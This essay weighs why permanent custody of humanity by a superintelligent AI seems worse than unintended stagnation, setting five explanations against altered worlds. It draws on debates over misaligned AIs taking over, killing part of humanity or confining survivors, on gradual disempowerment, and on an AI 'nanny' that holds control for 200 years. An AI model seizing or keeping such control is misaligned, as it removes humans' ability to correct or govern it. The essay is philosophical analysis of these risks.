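Suppose one custodian holds a vote every thirty years and ignores the result, while another holds the same vote but would obey it. If people always vote to keep things as they are, they live the same lives for the same length of time under either custodian. Few of the cases that writers discuss isolate revisability this well. Enforced stagnation, as people usually imagine it, also makes people miserable, lasts longer than other kinds, keeps humanity on one planet and is someone's fault. Any of these differences could explain why it seems so much worse than stagnation that nobody intended.

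### Five explanations and six altered worlds

Revisability is one of five candidate explanations for why custody by a superintelligent AI is worse than stagnation from falling birth rates. The welfare explanation is that people live badly under custody, and the duration explanation is that custody lasts longer. The scale explanation is that a civilization that never progresses never settles other worlds, so it loses their resources and all the people who could have lived there. The wrongdoing explanation is that an agent imposes custody on people, while nobody is to blame for a slow fall in births.

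We can separate these explanations by starting from permanent custody at the living standards of the matched pair and changing it in one way at a time. The table shows how each altered world would rate against the original under each explanation.

| Altered world | Welfare level | Duration | Scale | Wrongdoer | Revisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody is very comfortable | better | same | same | same | same |
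| Custody ends after 200 years and progress restarts | same | better | better | same | same until then |
| People can end custody by vote but never do | same | same | same | same | better |
| Nature has closed every exit, with no custodian | same | same | same | better | same |
| A flourishing AI civilization fills the rest of the universe | same | same | better | same | same |
| People are poor, but nobody stops them from recovering | worse | better | better | better | better |

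The poor society that is free to recover is a bad test of revisability. Suppose its people live half as well as the custodian's subjects and expect to recover in five centuries. Most people would probably still choose it for their descendants, and its expected total over a hundred centuries is about 950, compared with 100 for permanent custody. That choice shows only that present comfort isn't decisive, because every other explanation also favors the poor society.

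### Comfortable survivors

A case in which people are held in very comfortable custody is a better test, and it resembles a real dispute. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25 percent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, took over the world. He expected such a takeover to kill about half of the people then alive.

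Greenblatt argues that the AIs would lose very little by keeping people alive. Sheltering everyone while the AIs built up their industry would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Slight kindness, or a trade with some other powerful being that cared about humans, might therefore be enough for them to keep people alive. The AIs might still kill many people to make the takeover easier. Greenblatt called the whole topic very speculative.

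Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that keeping people as they are now probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. But he welcomed what he saw as their shared view that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans, at best, as something like zoo animals. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, takes the same view and compares survival to a miracle cure that saves someone who has drunk poison but leaves them paralyzed from the neck down.

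Greenblatt and Soares disagree about whether anyone would survive, but they agree that survival under such an AI would be a disaster. The disaster needn't involve poverty, since Greenblatt thinks the AIs could give the survivors a whole star and lose almost nothing.

Their agreement is still weak evidence for revisability. Greenblatt's main example of why the future would be much less good is what the AIs would do with cosmic resources, which is a point about scale. Zoo animals have a small enclosure, a keeper and often a dull life, and someone who pities them could be responding to any of these.

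Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI has rewired their brains to approve of it. The survivors in his estimate can therefore still want to leave, which makes them worse off than Locke's contented man.

### A sliver of the universe

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if people soon build AI that can develop technology without them, humans will probably live well, but on a tiny share of the reachable universe. It assumes that the AIs care at least slightly about human welfare. The AIs would have no use for human labor, and so no reason to mistreat people as factory farms mistreat animals. Technology would take almost none of their resources, because in the long run only matter and energy would be scarce.

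On this view, the small share is itself the loss. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach. With only a small fraction of them, no human mind could grow to match the strongest AIs, and limited reserves would restrict how long people and civilizations could last after the stars burned out. The AIs could easily fix almost any other human problem, but to give humans a larger share, they would have to give up resources that even a superintelligence values.

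This is an unusually pure version of the scale explanation. The essay assumes that superintelligence will govern humanity's future whether AIs seize power or humans succeed in giving them good values. Superintelligence therefore governs in both the good and the bad outcomes, which differ mainly in how much humanity gets.

If humanity could either have a thousand galaxies under an AI it can never remove or govern itself around a single star, scale would strongly favor the galaxies, while revisability would favor the star. Someone who finds this choice difficult probably cares about both.

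The scale explanation also depends on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* points out that AIs that destroyed humanity could go on to settle the cosmos themselves, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody to do so. AIs that kept humans alive on Earth but stopped them from progressing could also settle the cosmos. If the AIs' lives were good, the universe might lose little or nothing in scale, but the people on Earth would be just as stuck. Anyone who still thinks custody would be terrible must have a reason other than scale, unless they count only human lives.

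In most of these scenarios, whoever blocks recovery from stagnation also takes the resources. An AI strong enough to stop all human research could also claim the galaxies, and it would have a reason to, because people with large resources might use them to resist. Even imagined cases don't separate the two losses completely. If an AI took every other star but left people free to run Earth as they like, they still couldn't change how the stars were divided. If it instead blocked every way out of stagnation but left the rest of the universe empty, people would still never reach the stars. Horror at an AI takeover is therefore poor evidence about revisability, unless we know which part of the loss prompts it.

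### Custody with a deadline

If custody ends automatically after 200 years, most of the loss of time and scale disappears, but people have no say until then. By Greenblatt's rough figures, the AIs would lose about a billionth of the reachable resources from a delay of up to three years, so they would lose less than a ten-millionth from a delay of 200 years. That delay is also shorter than the 500 years the undirected world would take to recover on average in the earlier example. If progress restarted at the deadline, this custody would be better than ordinary undirected stagnation in both duration and scale. It would be worse in revisability, since anyone born in the first 110 years who lived to ninety would spend their whole life under the custodian.

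Someone could find 200 years of such custody tolerable and still think revisability matters a lot. If losing a say for 10,000 years is terrible, losing it for 200 years should be about a fiftieth as bad. A deadline shortens every loss at once, so we can't use it to tell which loss made permanent custody so bad.

Goertzel (2011) seriously proposes a version of this idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He describes an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge robot force. It would block dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a far greater intelligence safely, and it would have to give up control within 200 years, a limit he calls somewhat arbitrary. The abstract of his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a nanny designed to prevent that greater intelligence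 permanently, but the original proposal rejects permanent limits on technology.

Goertzel's nanny differs from the custodian in the table in two ways. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so people would live much better. It would also hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than to people, so the stagnation could end without anyone regaining a say. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* doubted that the handover would work, because the successor would itself be a threatening technology and preparing it would require the kind of research that the nanny is supposed to prevent.

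### Closed exits without a custodian

Stagnation could also be permanent without a custodian, if births never recovered and the remaining scientific problems proved impossible for both people and AI. This case goes well beyond the late-delay trap in Jones's model, which people can still escape by making large sacrifices. People here would live as well as the custodian's subjects, for as long and on the same planet, and would be equally unable to end the stagnation. Every explanation except wrongdoing therefore predicts that their world is exactly as bad as permanent custody.

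If custody still seems worse, revisability can't be the reason, just as it couldn't explain the difference between the two islands. Wrongdoing might not be the reason either. The custodian might sincerely believe it is protecting people, or it might be a machine that nobody can sensibly blame, built by people who died thousands of years ago. Domination, in Pettit's sense, is a better explanation because it doesn't require the custodian to be at fault.

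Humans could also lose control to AI without any one AI ruling them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments may replace people with AI simply because it works better, and that those that refuse will fall behind. Until now, institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them, and the same might happen to a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Those companies could also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which would make the trend harder to stop. The loss of control could be irreversible even if nobody had planned it.

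In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose influence. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. They think losing the ability to direct economic resources would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life never fell below its current level.

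Neither low welfare nor a wrongdoer can explain that judgment. Loss of control is a natural explanation, but so is scale, because almost all economic activity in this scenario ends up serving AI instead of people. The scenario also shows that people could lose the power to change course without stagnation, since the economy and technology keep advancing.

### A halt that people choose

People could also cause stagnation by refusing to develop advanced AI. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that this would mean perpetual technological stagnation. In its example, humanity lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as in the twenty-first century, until a supervolcano erupts or an asteroid hits. The essay describes this loss as comparable to extinction.

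That comparison assumes a permanent halt, but the main proposals are for temporary ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs and research toward superintelligence. The ban might last for decades, but only until development could proceed safely. More than 71,000 people have signed a statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

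Good intentions don't guarantee that a halt will end, so the rules for ending it matter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly covered withdrawal by a single country. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

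A halt that people can repeal is unlikely to last 100,000 years. For it to have a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, the chance of repeal would have to be about 1 in 144,000 each year, assuming it were the same every year. If the chance of repeal were 1 percent a year, the halt would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

But repeal could also become less likely over time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a brief pause could become a permanent ban. He compares ending the pause to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can fully intend to do and still keep putting off. Each new generation of leaders might also have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. If only the leading company paused, for example, the pause would end when a rival caught up. He is more concerned about a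 single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

A chosen halt is therefore revisable, though it might last a very long time. If it lasted 100,000 years, people would lose as much time and as many galaxies as if a custodian had imposed the same ban, so scale and duration can't explain why the custodian's ban would be worse. The explanation could be that people can lift their own ban, or that they have no master, but comparing these two cases can't show which.

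### If unborn people count for little

Most of the loss of scale consists of people who will never exist. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that most moral theories don't aim to create as many conscious beings as possible, so the case for preventing stagnation has narrower support than the case for preventing extinction. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on huge future populations, but a weaker one against other reasons to regret stagnation, such as the discoveries people would never make.

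A person-affecting view considers only the interests of people who already exist, so it doesn't count empty galaxies as a loss to those who might have been born there. Bostrom applies this view to AI. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old. Building superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

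Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100 percent, since it might not kill everyone, and he cites Greenblatt among others. Greenblatt's numbers show how this could be. If half of all people died in a takeover and the survivors got the same medicine, average life expectancy would be about 700 years, still far more than 40. (An AI that kept people alive might not give them the medicine.)

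The model counts only how long and how well people live, so it treats permanent rule by an AI as a loss only if their lives become shorter or worse. Bostrom uses this standard for one paper and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but the standard shows how much someone who judges outcomes purely by welfare could accept.

Even if unborn people don't count, the loss of self-government still matters because people alive today would bear it themselves. If custody came with the medicine, they would bear it for about 1,400 years. On a person-affecting view that also values self-government, this loss could be most of what is wrong with comfortable custody. It would make up a larger share of the wrong only because the loss of scale no longer counts, since the loss of self-government itself would be no larger. Someone with this view might still accept custody in exchange for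 the extra centuries of life.

### A vote that nobody uses

The best test of revisability keeps everything else the same, including who caused the stagnation. Suppose a conqueror builds a custodian without asking anyone, and then dies. In one world, the custodian obeys nobody. In the other, the conqueror has built it to reliably restart progress if a majority votes for that. Every thirty years for ten thousand years, people in both worlds vote to stay stagnant. They live equally well, never leave Earth and owe their situation to the same crime. The worlds therefore don't differ in welfare, duration, scale or wrongdoing, so if the second is better, it must be because its people could have ended the stagnation.

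Goertzel's AI nanny comes close to the second world but doesn't reach it. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. But the nanny would judge what people would oppose, a narrow majority might not be enough to stop it, and it isn't clear that staying in power would count as an action the inhibition covers.

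Intuitions about this test are hard to trust, because all 333 votes over ten thousand years would have to favor staying. If each had only a 1 percent chance of going the other way, the chance of that would be about 3.5 percent. As with Locke's locked room, someone who strongly prefers the world with the vote may be responding to the possibility of recovery, which the example rules out.

The vote also gives people power over the custodian, so it reduces domination as well as increasing revisability. We can separate these effects by comparing two worlds that nobody controls, both of which stay stagnant for ten thousand years. In one, people could have recovered at any time but never thought it worth the sacrifice. In the other, recovery was impossible, but nobody found out because nobody tried. People live equally well in both. The first still seems slightly better, but the difference looks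 much smaller than the one between a custodian that would obey a vote and one that wouldn't. If that impression is right, an unused power to change course matters mainly when someone else would otherwise hold it.
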